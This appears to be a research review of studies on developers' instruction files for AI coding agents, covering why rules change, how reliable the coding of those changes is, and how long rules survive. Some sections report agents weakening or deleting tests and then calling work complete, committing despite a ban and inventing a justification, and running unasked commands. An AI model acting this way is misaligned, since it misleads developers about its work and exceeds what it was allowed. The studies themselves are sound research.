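| Context enrichment | Background knowledge that the AI lacked | 134 | 26.22% |
| Synchronization | Keeping up with changes in the code or tools | 96 | 18.79% |
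| Refinement | Clearer or narrower wording with the same intent | 90 | 17.61% |
| Correction | Responses to hallucinations, buggy code or unwanted behaviour | 32 | 6.26% |
| Pruning | Removal of obsolete or redundant rules | 9 | 1.76% |

The filter is the more reliable part of Cai and colleagues' work, because the models agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another. In Zarzycki's census, by contrast, the models agreed with one another far more than with the human reviewer. Cai and colleagues report no kappa for the six reasons, so it is unclear how often a second reader would have agreed that a change was a correction.

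### Why developers give a different answer

Cai and colleagues asked 99 developers what prompts them to modify existing rule files. The most common answer was correcting AI errors, chosen by 77 developers (77.78%), ahead of refinement at 63.64%. Cai and colleagues attribute the gap between 77.78% and 6.26% to negativity bias, the tendency of bad experiences to leave a stronger impression than neutral ones. On this account, developers remember the frustration of fixing an agent's mistakes and forget the many times they added a rule for a new feature.

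Memory may well work like that, but the two figures could differ without it because the survey counts people and the mining counts edits. A developer who makes 27 routine changes and one correction can truthfully name correction as a trigger, even though only one of the 28 edits is a correction.

The paper's own numbers allow a rough check. The 55 projects with changes had an average of 28 rule changes each. Four-fifths of the 83 projects had only one or two contributors, so a project's changes are close to one person's output. If each change independently had a 6.26% chance of being a correction, the chance that a developer had made at least one in 28 changes would be

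$$1 - (1 - 0.0626)^{28} \approx 0.84$$

This is slightly above the 77.78% in the survey. Developers with perfect memories could have given the same answers.

The check is crude because some projects changed their rules far more than others, and because respondents were asked for "primary triggers", a stricter criterion than having corrected an error once. The respondents also came from a wider pool than the 83 projects. Cai and colleagues wrote to people who had edited rule files in public repositories between June 2025 and January 2026, whereas the mined histories stop in October 2025. Only 117 people replied to 2,140 delivered invitations, and those with complaints about their agents may have been more likely to reply.

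Negativity bias is possible, but the gap isn't evidence for it. A better test would be to ask developers about particular edits soon after they made them, then ask the same developers what usually prompts their edits, and compare the answers.

### How many of the edits could be corrections

The 6.26% is a share of the changes with a clear reason. For the other 1,029 changes, the cause is unknown. If Cai and colleagues coded the 511 correctly, the true share of corrections among all 1,540 changes lies between two extremes:

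$$\frac{32}{1540} = 2.1\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{32 + 1029}{1540} = 68.9\%$$

The lower figure is right only if none of the unexplained changes was a correction, and the upper figure only if all of them were. Neither is likely, but the data alone don't rule out any value in between.

The 6.26% figure may not hold for the whole set, because corrections probably leave fewer traces than other changes do. When a developer adds a rule for a new module, the module's files are often in the same commit, so the change passes the test of having a clear reason. But if a developer corrects an agent in a chat and then adds a rule, the commit may contain only the rule. Unless the commit message explains it, the change ends up among the 1,029.

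Suppose changes with other causes are $k$ times as likely as corrections to have a clear reason. Of the changes with a clear reason, 32 were corrections and 479 had other causes, so the estimated share of corrections among all changes is $32k/(479 + 32k)$.

| Assumed $k$ | Estimated share of corrections |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% |
| 2 | 11.8% |
| 4 | 21.1% |
| 10 | 40.1% |

These values of $k$ are invented, since nobody has measured it. Researchers could measure it by asking developers to explain a random sample of their own edits, then checking which of their reasons an outsider could have recovered.

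Both bounds also depend on the 32 changes being correctly classified as corrections. Cai and colleagues classed a change as a correction if it introduced a negative constraint, such as "Do NOT", or came with a fix-related commit message. Either can appear when no agent has failed. A team might write a negative constraint to ban a library for licensing reasons, and a message such as "fix lint errors and add rule" doesn't show whether an agent caused the errors. The paper doesn't break down the 32 by type of evidence, so readers can't tell how many would still count under a stricter definition. If none did, the lower bound would be zero.

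The criteria could also have put real corrections in other categories. Refinement includes restricting overly broad AI behaviour, and context enrichment supplies knowledge the AI lacked. A developer may well discover either need by watching an agent get something wrong. If all 90 refinements were corrections, the bounds would rise to 7.9% and 74.7%.

Cai and colleagues suggest that developers often deal with AI errors by adding negative constraints rather than by editing existing rules, but this conclusion partly results from how the changes were coded. A coder who uses negative wording to identify corrections will find that corrections have negative wording. The preference for adding rules also isn't specific to corrections. Additions make up 22 of the 32 corrections (68.75%) and 322 of all 511 explained changes (63.0%).

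A developer can respond to one incident by changing several rules, so even a perfect count of corrective changes would not equal the number of failures.

### How seldom anyone records the reason

Developers could make this inference unnecessary by writing down their reasons, but in Zarzycki's census, 74.0% of directives (statements that require, forbid, recommend or permit something) come without a reason. Although 82.9% of repositories include at least one reason, only 10.8% cite an incident or evidence. The share that mentions an actual failure may be lower still, because the category also covers evidence other than incidents.

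Prohibitions appear in 77.8% of instruction sets, although they make up only 15.8% of a typical repository's directives. At least 67% of repositories prohibit something without citing an incident or evidence anywhere in their instructions. A researcher who assumed that each prohibition followed a failure would be guessing in most cases. The missing reasons also affect maintainers, who find it harder to delete a rule when nobody remembers its purpose.

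The census figures cover only the text of the files, and commit histories might contain more information. Wang and colleagues examined 6,957 commits that revised 3,159 skills. They had three language models assign each commit one of nine intents, but the models' majority labels agreed with a human annotator's at a kappa of only 0.61. They therefore reported shares from 120 commits the annotator had labelled by hand. Of these, 28% added content, 20% followed a change in code or tooling, and 18% corrected an error.

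The last figure is about three times Cai and colleagues' share of corrections, but the two aren't comparable because an "error" in a skill can be a wrong path or an outdated command that the developer spotted without any agent running into it. The sample is also small, so the true share could plausibly be between about 12% and 26%.

Edits motivated by a particular model are rarer. Five of the 120 commits (4.2%) targeted a model or platform, and 0.4% of all commit subjects named a model version. Wang and colleagues note that maintainers may react to a new model without mentioning it.

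*How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, collected 84,200 skills with 750,898 commits and analysed the motives behind changes to 5,628 of the more actively revised skills. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had to assign exactly one motive to each changed part of a skill. The four categories come from research on software maintenance: corrective (repairing a defect), adaptive (keeping up with outside changes), perfective (improving something that already works) and preventive (reducing future risk). Perfective changes made up 50.37% of the total.

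The model could propose a new category, but it could not answer that the reason was unclear. Cai and colleagues allowed that answer, and it applied to two-thirds of their changes. The larger study's labels are therefore complete because of its instructions to the model, not because it had better evidence. The model's motive labels matched human labels 84% of the time in a check of 404 commits, but the human coders were also inferring intent from diffs and messages. The researchers reviewed 1,156 commits that the model had labelled as security improvements and kept only 876 as valid.

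Forcing a choice between perfective and corrective can hide that an edit was both, which may be true of two of the paper's examples. In a skill called tilt, a developer added a section of commands that check the status of resources and wait until they are ready. Huang and colleagues present this as an improvement in completeness. The developer may have only noticed a gap while rereading the skill, but an agent may also have reported success before an update had taken effect. In a skill called design, a developer added visualization keywords to the description that determines when an agent loads it. The paper describes this as making the skill easier to find, and a developer might do that after seeing an agent fail to load the skill for a chart.

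### A planned study of intent

*How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?*, by Voria and colleagues, sets out a more transparent procedure for instruction files. The researchers plan to draw a random sample from the more than 10,000 commits that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues collected. For each commit, annotators would read the message, the diff and both versions of the file, and check the surrounding code changes when needed. At least two people would label every change independently, and a commit could get several labels.

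The plan requires the coders to reach a kappa of at least 0.70 before anyone classifies the remaining commits, possibly with a language model. If the coders fell short, they would revise their definitions and try again. The kappa would measure agreement on reasons, which Cai and colleagues' study does not do.

The plan has two gaps that matter for finding failures. It doesn't list linked issues or reviews as evidence, though the best explanations tend to be there. It also describes no category for changes whose intent the annotators can't identify, so they might feel obliged to choose a motive, as Huang and colleagues' model had to. Cai and colleagues note that the plan reported no findings on motives, and no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

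### Grading the evidence

If coders can only answer yes or no, they have to either guess or discard most edits. The scheme below avoids both problems by using four grades, which coders should apply to each rule change separately.

- **Documented:** someone has described what an agent did wrong and connected this edit to it, in a commit message, comment, issue or review.
- **Probable:** the record attributes this kind of mistake to agents, or several independent traces point to one, but nothing connects the edit to a particular incident.
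- **Possible:** an agent's failure would explain the edit, but so would something else, and the record doesn't settle it.
- **None:** the record supports a different cause, or the rule is not about an agent's mistakes.

An edit should be graded no higher than "possible" on its wording alone, however emphatic, or on its timing alone. Most of Cai and colleagues' 1,029 unexplained changes would probably get that grade too. Four real edits show how the scheme works.

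| Edit | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| New rule to put internal web clients on a security allowlist | A note traces the rule to a reviewer's comment on an agent's omission | Documented |
| Fedora's first AGENTS.md | The commit message lists mistakes that AI tools make without the file | Probable |
| New section in the tilt skill on waiting for resources | The commands would prevent a premature report of success | Possible |
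| Removal of an update check from the deep-research skill | The skill itself had told agents to run the check | None |

The allowlist rule meets the highest standard because a reader can trace it to the mistake. Fedora's message attributes specific errors to AI tools but doesn't identify an occasion when an agent made them. A link to one rejected contribution would raise the corresponding rule to "documented". The tilt skill's grade is based on Huang and colleagues' description of the change, and a commit message or issue that mentioned an agent could raise it.

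The deep-research edit, also from Huang and colleagues, is the least obvious of the four. The skill contained an automatic update check that ran repeatedly after agents had finished their tasks, and the developer removed it to save unnecessary steps. The repeated checks were clearly unwanted, but the agents were following their instructions, so counting this as an agent failure would blame the model for a developer's decision. The grade would change if, for example, the skill had asked for one check a day and agents had run it after every task.

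Coders can use the grades to bound the number of corrective edits. The minimum counts only documented edits, and the maximum also counts probable and possible ones. This is the same calculation as for Cai and colleagues' data, except that the minimum no longer depends on negative wording.

GHAgentFiles contains far too many edits for people to grade by hand. A language model could sort them first, and two people would then independently grade a random sample from each category, including "none". A correction written as a positive rule with an uninformative commit message can look like ordinary documentation. If the model regularly labels such corrections "none", only a check of that category will reveal the error.

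## Which kinds of misbehaviour the rules describe

A rule describes what a developer wants, so a researcher studying failures has to infer what an agent would have done without it. For example, "Run tests before committing", a line from a commit that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues reproduce, implies that an agent committed code it had not tested. Most rules also have an innocent explanation, so the table below lists both the possible failure and the innocent explanation for four rules. The first is the rule quoted above, the second comes from *Beyond the Prompt* (Jiang and Nam, 2026), a study of Cursor rules in 401 repositories, and Cai and colleagues found the other two.

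| Rule | Failure it implies | Innocent reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Run tests before committing" | The agent committed untested code | The team expects the same of people |
| "Do not run test-teardown even if tests are successful" | The agent dismantled the test set-up unasked | The developer guessed that it might |
| "Use environment variables for all API keys and configuration" | The agent wrote a key into the code | Standard advice from a style guide |
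| "Use UPPER_SNAKE_CASE for constants" | The agent named constants some other way | House style |

Since the wording can't settle which reading is right, each implied failure should keep the grade of the edit it came from.

### Grouping and counting

The next step is to group rules that imply the same behaviour. The published taxonomies don't do this, because they sort rules by topic. Cai and colleagues have 25 categories under five headings, and only one heading, with 11.49% of the rules, is about how the AI should behave. Many rules that imply a failure are under the other four. For example, Cai and colleagues put a rule to run the tests before committing under workflow conventions, their largest category at 9.29% of rules, and the rule about API keys under environment configuration, not security. Jiang and Nam's 20 codes and Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues' 16 instruction types have the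 same limitation. Testing is the most common of the 16 types, in 75.9% of files, but this counts any file that gives the test command.

Zarzycki's census comes closest to a list of behaviours. It divides rules into 57 subjects, one of which is verification before declaring work done.

Counting repositories is a better way to learn how many projects have had trouble with something than counting lines or rules, because a few long files can dominate a total. Three of Cai and colleagues' 83 projects have more than 400 rules each, and together they supply at least 16% of all the rules in the study. Jiang and Nam report both lines and repositories. Instructions to stay consistent with existing code make up about 1% of lines but appear in 38% of repositories, while descriptions of what parts of the project do make up 26% of lines and appear in 71% of repositories. The descriptions are therefore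 about 26 times as common when measured by lines, but less than twice as common when measured by repositories.

### Unchecked work and hollow tests

Rules on verification before declaring work done appear in 49.7% of the census repositories, more than any other specific subject. The implied failure is that an agent reports success without running the build or the tests. One of Cai and colleagues' projects has a numbered routine headed "MANDATORY WORKFLOW BEFORE COMMITTING", in which the agent runs the tests and may commit only if they pass. Of the 1,345 census files with rules on pull request descriptions, 27.2% require a test plan or other evidence of verification.

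A related group of rules concerns honesty about the work. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul et al., 2026) compared 40,079 configuration files from 8,893 repositories with Australia's eight AI ethics principles and found statements matching at least one principle in 61.5% of repositories. The statements on transparency were mostly instructions for the agent to explain its work and report it honestly to developers and maintainers. The study counted any statement whose content fitted a principle, including plain good engineering practice, so the 61.5% doesn't measure how many projects had caught an agent lying.

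Rules on writing tests appear in 48.2% of census repositories. Zarzycki's breakdown of the 2,586 files with such rules shows that most of the rules are ordinary requirements.

| What the rules cover | Files with a requirement | Files with a prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Tests must accompany changes | 28.2% | 1.9% |
| Regression test for each bug fix | 14.3% | 0.3% |
| Test behaviour, not implementation | 8.7% | 4.6% |
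| Trivial tests | 3.6% | 8.1% |
| Tests that an agent skips, loosens or removes | 3.1% | 4.9% |

Only the last two rows clearly describe misbehaviour. An agent told to make the tests pass can fix the code, but it can also loosen or remove the tests. About 127 files forbid loosening or removing tests, or 1.9% of the 6,578 files whose statements Zarzycki analysed. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because a developer can phrase the same rule as a duty, such as leaving existing tests intact, and a model might then classify it as a requirement. If no file phrased the rule both ways, the share of files with test-writing rules that address weakened tests would be 8.0%, not 4.9%.

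It is harder to tell from a rule whether agents have been writing hollow tests, which can pass even when the code is broken. The AGENTS.md file of Compass, a web project, includes a rule to test through user interactions "rather than internal implementation details". The rule would prevent some hollow tests, because a test of internal details can keep passing while the page is broken. But many experienced programmers would give a new colleague the same advice, so the rule may not be a response to anything an agent did.

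One incident can belong to both groups. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists a public bug report in which Claude Opus repeatedly deleted or weakened unit tests, despite rules in CLAUDE.md about writing tests first, and then reported the features as complete. Someone coding this incident should record two failures, since a project could prevent one without preventing the other.

### Actions that nobody asked for

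The developer who banned test-teardown added "I will do that manually or request it explicitly". The developer accepts the command when a person asks for it but objects to the agent deciding to run it without permission. That lack of permission separates overreach from an ordinary mistake, and it makes overreach hard to find by searching for dangerous commands.

Agents can also change code in ways they were not asked to. LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models, has a CLAUDE.md that tells agents to keep the names and positions of arguments in public functions. Its example of a bad change renames an argument from `user_id` to `id`, which would break any program that uses the old name. The rule could be a response to an incident, but the maintainers of a library with many users have good reason to write it anyway. In a laboratory benchmark, *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026),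 agents rarely changed function signatures but made unintended changes to function bodies in up to 59.33% of cases.

The census has no separate figure for changing more than the task required. The closest figure is for review rules about scope, which appear in 10.2% of the 401 files with code review rules. This category covers scope creep, splitting large pull requests and limiting comments to problems that the change introduced. Because these rules are instructions for a reviewer, they show that maintainers worry about scope, but not which agent exceeded it.

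Unwanted commits and destructive commands both involve acting without permission, but destructive commands can do more harm because deleted work may be gone for good, while a developer can usually undo a commit. Gao and colleagues found that statements on accountability mostly require human approval, which would cover both. A "never commit" rule in one CLAUDE.md is known from a bug report that Claude Code committed anyway and then made up a justification. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* also lists this report. For destructive commands, the git safety guard skill is a better example than most written rules because its text describes the lost work that led to it.

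Secrets such as passwords and access tokens need a separate group because an agent can expose them while doing what someone asked. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, collected security rules from 481 CLAUDE.md files, including "Do not run rails credentials" and "Never commit secrets or tokens". The first forbids a command that handles stored credentials, and the second forbids publishing them. Yan counts a rule as security-related if breaking it could expose or alter data, interrupt a system, bypass a required approval or harm privacy. This definition also covers some rules against destructive commands and unapproved actions, so Yan's total is not a count of rules about secrets alone.

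### Inventions, duplicates and broken conventions

Language models sometimes state things that aren't true or call functions that don't exist. One project studied by Cai and colleagues has a general instruction to address this, "Always verify information before presenting it", and also forbids speculation without evidence. Other rules name a specific interface. Jiang and Nam quote one that requires the agent to check, before generating any code, that it is importing from `@trigger.dev/sdk/v3`, and to "STOP and FIX" if it isn't.

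An agent that imports from the wrong path may have invented that path or learned an older one that was once correct, and the rule would be the same either way. Some of these rules come from the software's maker. Papermark, a document-sharing project, copied a similar line from trigger.dev's repository, so the line may reflect trigger.dev's experience with many users rather than anything that happened at Papermark.

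Agents typically duplicate code when they fail to find an existing helper function and write a new one. Jiang and Nam found the rule "Prefer iteration and modularization over code duplication" in several repositories. None of the taxonomies has a separate count for rules about duplication. Even a count would be weak evidence of this failure, because programmers gave one another the same advice long before agents existed. A rule telling the agent to search a named folder for existing helpers would be stronger evidence, because it would address a specific mistake.

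Code conventions and quality is the largest area, with at least one rule in 74.4% of the repositories in the census. Some of these rules are general, like "Follow existing patterns from similar components", and others are specific to a framework, like the rule to use WordPress's own package instead of importing React directly. An agent trained on a lot of React code may well write the direct import, which works in other projects but is wrong in this one.

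Many convention rules probably don't record a failure, though. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* found that 62 of 100 popular projects' files restate rules that linters or similar tools already check. (A linter is a program that finds style problems and likely errors in code.) If the linter runs automatically, it catches the agent's mistake within seconds, and the developer has little reason to write a rule about it. If the agent keeps forgetting to run the linter, the developer might write such a rule, but a rule to run the linter would be more useful.

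### Missing knowledge and taste

A file that gives the build command supplies a fact, and an agent that lacks that fact hasn't misbehaved. Sometimes the file itself is wrong. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues show a commit that changes `pnpm setup` to `pnpm run setup` in a list of commands, so an agent that ran the earlier command was following its instructions.

One way to separate rules that correct misbehaviour from rules that supply missing knowledge is to ask whether a careful newcomer could have found the answer in the repository. If so, an agent that guessed instead of looking misbehaved, even though a single line in the file would fix either problem. The WordPress rule probably describes misbehaviour, because the surrounding code would show which package to import. A rule telling the agent that it no longer needs a certain plugin after an upgrade probably supplies missing knowledge.

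Rules of taste need a different test, which is whether another competent project would want the opposite. AI attribution is clearly a matter of taste by this test. Among files with rules on commit messages, more prohibit crediting an AI than require it, but for pull request descriptions, 5.7% require disclosure of AI use and 1.9% prohibit it. Files with review rules are also split on style, with about 7.0% telling reviewers to check it and 7.7% telling them to leave it alone. By contrast, it is hard to imagine a project that wants its agents to weaken tests so that they pass.

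Some rules concern matters of taste, such as a ban on AI co-author lines. An agent that adds such a line misbehaves only if the project has already banned it, so the rule's first appearance isn't evidence of a failure. A later edit that repeats the rule in stronger terms could be.

### Prohibitions written as precautions

Developers don't need to see a disaster before they forbid it. Suppose that a failure occurs in a share $p$ of tasks and costs $H$ minutes each time, and that keeping a rule in the file costs $c$ minutes per task in slower or less focused work. If the rule always worked, it would be worth having whenever

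$$pH > c$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent would delete important data in one task out of 10,000, losing 40 hours of work, and would order imports wrongly in one task out of 20, losing one minute. The expected loss per task is 0.24 minutes for the deletion and 0.05 minutes for the imports. The rule against deletion would therefore save almost five times as much time, although the failure is 500 times rarer and the developer has probably never seen it. This makes prohibitions on destructive commands and leaked secrets especially likely to be precautions.

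Other prohibitions come from templates. The AGENTS.md of Compass lists one test command as taking about two seconds and adds the warning "NEVER CANCEL". It is unlikely that anyone wrote this after an agent cancelled a two-second run, though agents may well cancel slow commands. A more plausible source is a generator or template that attaches the warning to every command.

The rules that look most like records of misbehaviour are often copied. Jiang and Nam found that 28.7% of all lines in the Cursor rules they studied were exact duplicates, and that the proportion was higher among instructions about how the model should behave than among descriptions of the project. They suggest that instructions about behaviour are easier to reuse in other projects. Copying is therefore especially likely to inflate counts of rules about agent conduct.

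### Rare rules and common failures

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found security instructions in only 14.8% of files and performance instructions in 14.5%. Agents may still write insecure or slow code often. Insecure code often runs normally, and failures that go unnoticed seldom lead to a rule. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues also point out that developers may handle security through code review, static analysis or automated scanners, or add the instructions later.

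The share also depends heavily on how researchers count.

| Study | What was counted | Share about security |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Rules in 83 projects built with AI editors | 4.0% |
| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | Files, labelled by people | 14.8% |
| Yan | Lines and sentences with words such as "must" or "never" | 18.7% |
| Zarzycki | Files, labelled by a model and then corrected | 28% |
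| Jiang and Nam | Repositories with Cursor rules | 34% |

Part of the spread comes from the units counted. Security makes up 2% of lines in Jiang and Nam's data but appears in a third of repositories. Security rules also differ in subject. "Use parameterized queries, never concatenate SQL", one of Cai and colleagues' examples, is about writing secure code, while "Never commit secrets or tokens" is about the agent's own actions. A tally of misbehaviour should count the two kinds separately, because an agent can break the first rule through ignorance and the second through carelessness with secrets it already has.

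Keyword searches also miss some rules. Yan had a security practitioner read 50 files in full to see what the search had missed. It had found 66.3% of the 95 security rules in those files, or about 63. A search can miss a rule like the API key one in the table of examples, which has none of the usual words such as "must", "never" or "do not".

Models add errors of their own. Zarzycki's model initially found security content in 41.8% of files. To correct this, Zarzycki tested it on 324 files that people had already labelled and applied a standard formula:

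$$\hat{p} = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Here $q$ is the share of files that the model labels, $Se$ is the chance that it labels a file with security content, and $Sp$ is the chance that it doesn't label a file without security content. The corrected share is 28%, with an interval of 22% to 33%. The drop from 41.8% to 28% implies that the model wrongly labelled roughly a fifth of the files without security content. The corrected share is still well above 14.8%. This difference may be real, because Zarzycki studied popular projects in October 2026, while Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues studied an earlier sample chosen for agent activity.

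Prevalence is also a poor guide to what developers care about. Cai and colleagues asked surveyed developers to rate the importance of each category from 1 to 5. Workflow conventions, the category with the most rules, ranked in the lowest quarter, while system architecture had the highest rating, 4.25, but only 2.67% of the rules. Cai and colleagues think that small workflow problems cause frequent, visible annoyance and are easy to address in a short instruction, whereas architectural problems are hard to express that way. If they are right, rule counts overrepresent failures that are easy to describe as well as those that are easy to notice.

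### How reliable the sorting is

Zarzycki sorted 60 statements into the census categories without seeing the models' choices, then checked how the model had split them. The models agreed with one another far more than they agreed with Zarzycki.

| Comparison | What was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet and Opus | Codebook dimensions | Kappa of 0.76–0.89 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | Codebook dimensions | Kappa of 0.47–0.81 |
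| Zarzycki and the models | Rule, description or reference | Kappa of 0.33–0.40 |
| Zarzycki and the models | Subject area, out of 10 | 43–50% of statements |
| Zarzycki and the models | Specific subject, out of 57 | 32–37% of statements |

All three models are Anthropic's, so they may share habits that people don't have. Models also agreed more with each other than with people when Zarzycki applied Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues' 16 types to files that those researchers' coders had labelled. Kappa was 0.67–0.80 between models and 0.46–0.52 between models and people. High agreement among models therefore doesn't show that a human reader would understand a category the same way.

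The models seem to have understood the statements. Zarzycki accepted 57 of the 60 short descriptions that the model had written of each statement's subject. It is easier to accept a description after reading it than to choose the same category blind, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the problem is mostly the boundaries between categories. An instruction to run the linter before committing could reasonably go under code quality, version control or verification. The figures of 49.7% for verification and 48.2% for test writing depend on thousands of such choices, and their intervals overlap, so both are best read as "about half".

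People find some of these boundaries difficult too. Two of Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues' coders agreed on 80.3% of label assignments. When GPT-5 sorted the same files, it identified instructions about testing very well, with an F1 score of 0.94. (F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases that it finds, and 1 is perfect.) It did much worse on AI integration, which includes instructions on how an agent should behave. This type is the most relevant to misbehaviour, but it was among the hardest to identify automatically, and only 33% of the labels GPT-5 gave it were right.

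Jiang and Nam report a kappa of 0.71 between two people and about 0.65 between the model and each person. These figures probably overstate the method's reliability, because they come from the same 30 repositories that Jiang and Nam used to develop the categories and choose the examples in the model's prompt.

The wording of a prompt can change the result more than the choice of model does. In Gao and colleagues' first run, the prompt gave only the definitions of the ethics principles, and 13% of files were flagged by at least one of their two models. After people had labelled a sample, the researchers added examples of borderline cases to the prompt, and the share eventually rose to 39.4% of nearly the same set of files. The higher figure is better supported, because an early round of these changes raised weighted agreement with human labels on held-out files from a kappa of 0.39 to 0.80.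 The first estimate was therefore too low by about two thirds, even though it came from two models and a clear set of definitions.

Sorting by kind of failure should be easier when there is an account of what happened. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, two coding passes over a developer's ledger of 118 recorded failures showed substantial agreement on the category of failure. For edits with a documented cause, coders can therefore classify the incident first and the rule separately. Comparing the two labels would show how often coders choose the wrong kind of failure when they rely on a rule's wording, and that error rate could be applied to the much larger number of rules with no documented incident.

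## What the age and removal of a rule show

A rule's age or removal does not reliably show whether agents still make the mistake it forbids. Developers might leave a year-old rule against weakening tests in a project's CLAUDE.md after agents have stopped weakening them, or delete it while agents still do. A researcher therefore needs to know how long rules usually last and what makes people remove them.

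### How files grow and shrink

In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti followed individual rules through the histories of 1,867 repositories from the list that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues compiled, counting each imperative clause as one rule. A program matched the rules in each version of a file to those in the next, first by exact text and then by similarity. On 50 pairs of versions matched by hand, the program made no false matches and found 93.3% of the true ones.

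On average, the number of rules in a file rose by 226% over the file's life, but a minority of fast-growing files pulls this average up. The median file grew by only about 19%, and 26.6% of repositories lost rules overall. Still, Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found additions in 66 of their 100 sampled commits and deletions in only 19, and the median commit removed fewer than 15 words.

Chakrabarti's data contain 247,694 rule lifetimes, which ended as follows.

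| What happened to the rule | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still in the file when the history ended | 122,424 | 49.4% |
| Disappeared in a mass rewrite | 84,233 | 34.0% |
| Disappeared in an ordinary commit | 40,355 | 16.3% |
| Moved to another instruction file | 682 | 0.3% |

A mass rewrite is a commit that removes at least three quarters of a file's rules. Such commits account for 67.2% of all rule disappearances. The median rewrite removed 52 rules and added 12, and 30.6% of rewrites left the file empty. Only 5.0% of the commit subjects mention that the file had grown too long or needed trimming, and none mentions that the file had stopped working.

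Growth usually resumes after a rewrite. In the 52 files with a long enough history before and after the rewrite, the median file had been growing by 2.8% per commit, lost 73.1% of its rules, and then grew by 4.8% per commit. Similarly, in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, the developer's manual clean-up cut the project's rule text by 32%, and three weeks later the text had grown back by 27%.

The same developer had earlier capped the length of AGENTS.md, which shrank from 3,543 to 1,927 words within a day. Much of the text moved to skills and to files in subfolders. Chakrabarti did not study skills, so a rule that moved into one would probably count as deleted.

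### A model of forgetting

Chakrabarti says the files grow because adding a rule takes little effort, while deleting one may bring back a failure. A developer who doesn't know why a rule is there could remove it and see what happens, but this test can mislead, because if two rules prevent the same failure, it returns only when both are removed. A complete check would have to try every combination of rules. The median file ends up with 39 rules, which makes $2^{39}$ combinations, or about 550 billion. A developer who remembers why a rule was added only has to check whether that reason still applies.

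The model therefore assumes that developers delete a rule only if they can still recover the reason for it and the rule turns out to be unnecessary. The deletion hazard is the chance that someone deletes a rule at the next commit, given that it has survived so far. For a rule of age $a$, in commits to the file, the hazard is

$$h(a) = \text{recall}(a) \times s(a)$$

where $\text{recall}(a)$ is the chance that the reason is still recoverable and $s(a)$ is the chance that the rule is unnecessary. The model then assumes that recall fades by the same proportion at every commit, so that $\text{recall}(a) = e^{-ba}$. A larger $b$ means faster forgetting.

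To survive to age $a$, a rule has to escape deletion at every commit along the way:

$$S(a) = \prod_{k=1}^{a} \bigl(1 - h(k)\bigr)$$

If the hazard were constant, the hazards would add up without limit and every rule would eventually go. When recall fades geometrically, the sum has a ceiling. Since $s(a)$ can't exceed 1,

$$\sum_{a=1}^{\infty} h(a) \le \sum_{a=1}^{\infty} e^{-ba} = \frac{e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}$$

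which is finite. When the hazards have a finite sum and none of them equals 1, the product $S(a)$ levels off above zero. A fixed share of rules then stays forever. If developers keep adding rules at a steady rate, the file grows without limit even though the project's needs never change.

Chakrabarti uses repositories with at least five deletions to estimate that $b = 0.222$ and $s = 0.072$ at every age. With this value of $b$, recall halves every $\ln 2 / 0.222 = 3.1$ commits. The table shows the result of applying these estimates to 1,000 new rules, alongside the result for a hazard that never falls.

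| Age in commits | Recall | Hazard | Rules left | Rules left if the hazard stayed at 5.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5.8% | 942 | 942 |
| 3 | 51% | 3.7% | 866 | 837 |
| 5 | 33% | 2.4% | 820 | 743 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.8% | 769 | 552 |
| 20 | 1% | 0.1% | 748 | 305 |
| No limit | 0% | 0% | 745 | 0 |

The 745 rules in the last row are the 74.5% that Chakrabarti estimates developers never delete. This estimate counts only rules deleted one at a time, because the model leaves out mass rewrites. Rewrites had already removed 34% of all the rules in the data, so the estimate doesn't mean that three quarters of rules stay in their files for good.

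### Other reasons for a falling hazard

In the data, the hazard falls as rules get older. Forgetting would explain this, but several other explanations might too, and Chakrabarti tests the main ones.

Rules become less likely to be deleted as they age, which is good evidence that changing requirements are not the main cause of deletions. If they were, older rules would be more likely to be deleted. But rules may still go out of date without anyone removing them. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) examined three outdated instructions from real projects. Agents used one of them, an old test command, in 78 of 80 runs. A long-lasting rule may therefore be causing failures.

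Maintainers' limited time for pruning explains part of the fall in a rule's risk of deletion with age. If they spread a fixed amount of time over more and more rules, the number of deletions would stay flat as files grew. Instead, it rose with file size to the power of 0.74, so a file twice as long has about 67% more deletions, and each rule's risk is about 16% lower. The risk still fell with age after Chakrabarti controlled for file size.

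The rival explanation that is hardest to dismiss is that some rules are more fragile than others. Badly worded or mistaken rules are soon removed and sturdier ones remain, so the average hazard falls even if nobody forgets anything. Chakrabarti rejects this explanation because a standard model of such a mixture fits worse than a constant hazard. But that result depends on the estimation method. When he fitted each repository separately and combined the results, the forgetting model scored 0.815 on a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, and the mixture scored −0.482. When he fitted all the repositories together in a hierarchical model, the scores were much closer, at 0.658 for the forgetting model and 0.543 for the mixture.

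The choice between them also affects the 74.5%. In the mixture model, the hazard falls roughly in proportion to 1/age, which is too slow for the cumulative hazard to stay finite. Every rule would therefore eventually be removed, although rules would still accumulate.

The short time between commits also suggests that people don't remove rules because they have forgotten the reasons for them. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found a median gap of about a day between commits to Claude Code and Codex files, so 3.1 commits may take only about three days. Few developers forget that quickly why they wrote a line, although an agent that starts each session afresh might have no record of the reason. In the same study's sample, commits that deleted single lines came a median of 16.6 hours after the previous edit, compared with 36.7 hours for all commits. This looks more like people tidying up a recent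 draft than forgetting why they wrote it.

The pattern also appears in ordinary source code. *Code Lifespan Survival Analysis (CLSA)* (2026) builds on earlier research in which young lines of code faced the highest risk of deletion in every project. Programmers may also forget why they wrote code, so this doesn't rule out forgetting, but it makes a deletion risk that falls with age weak evidence for it.

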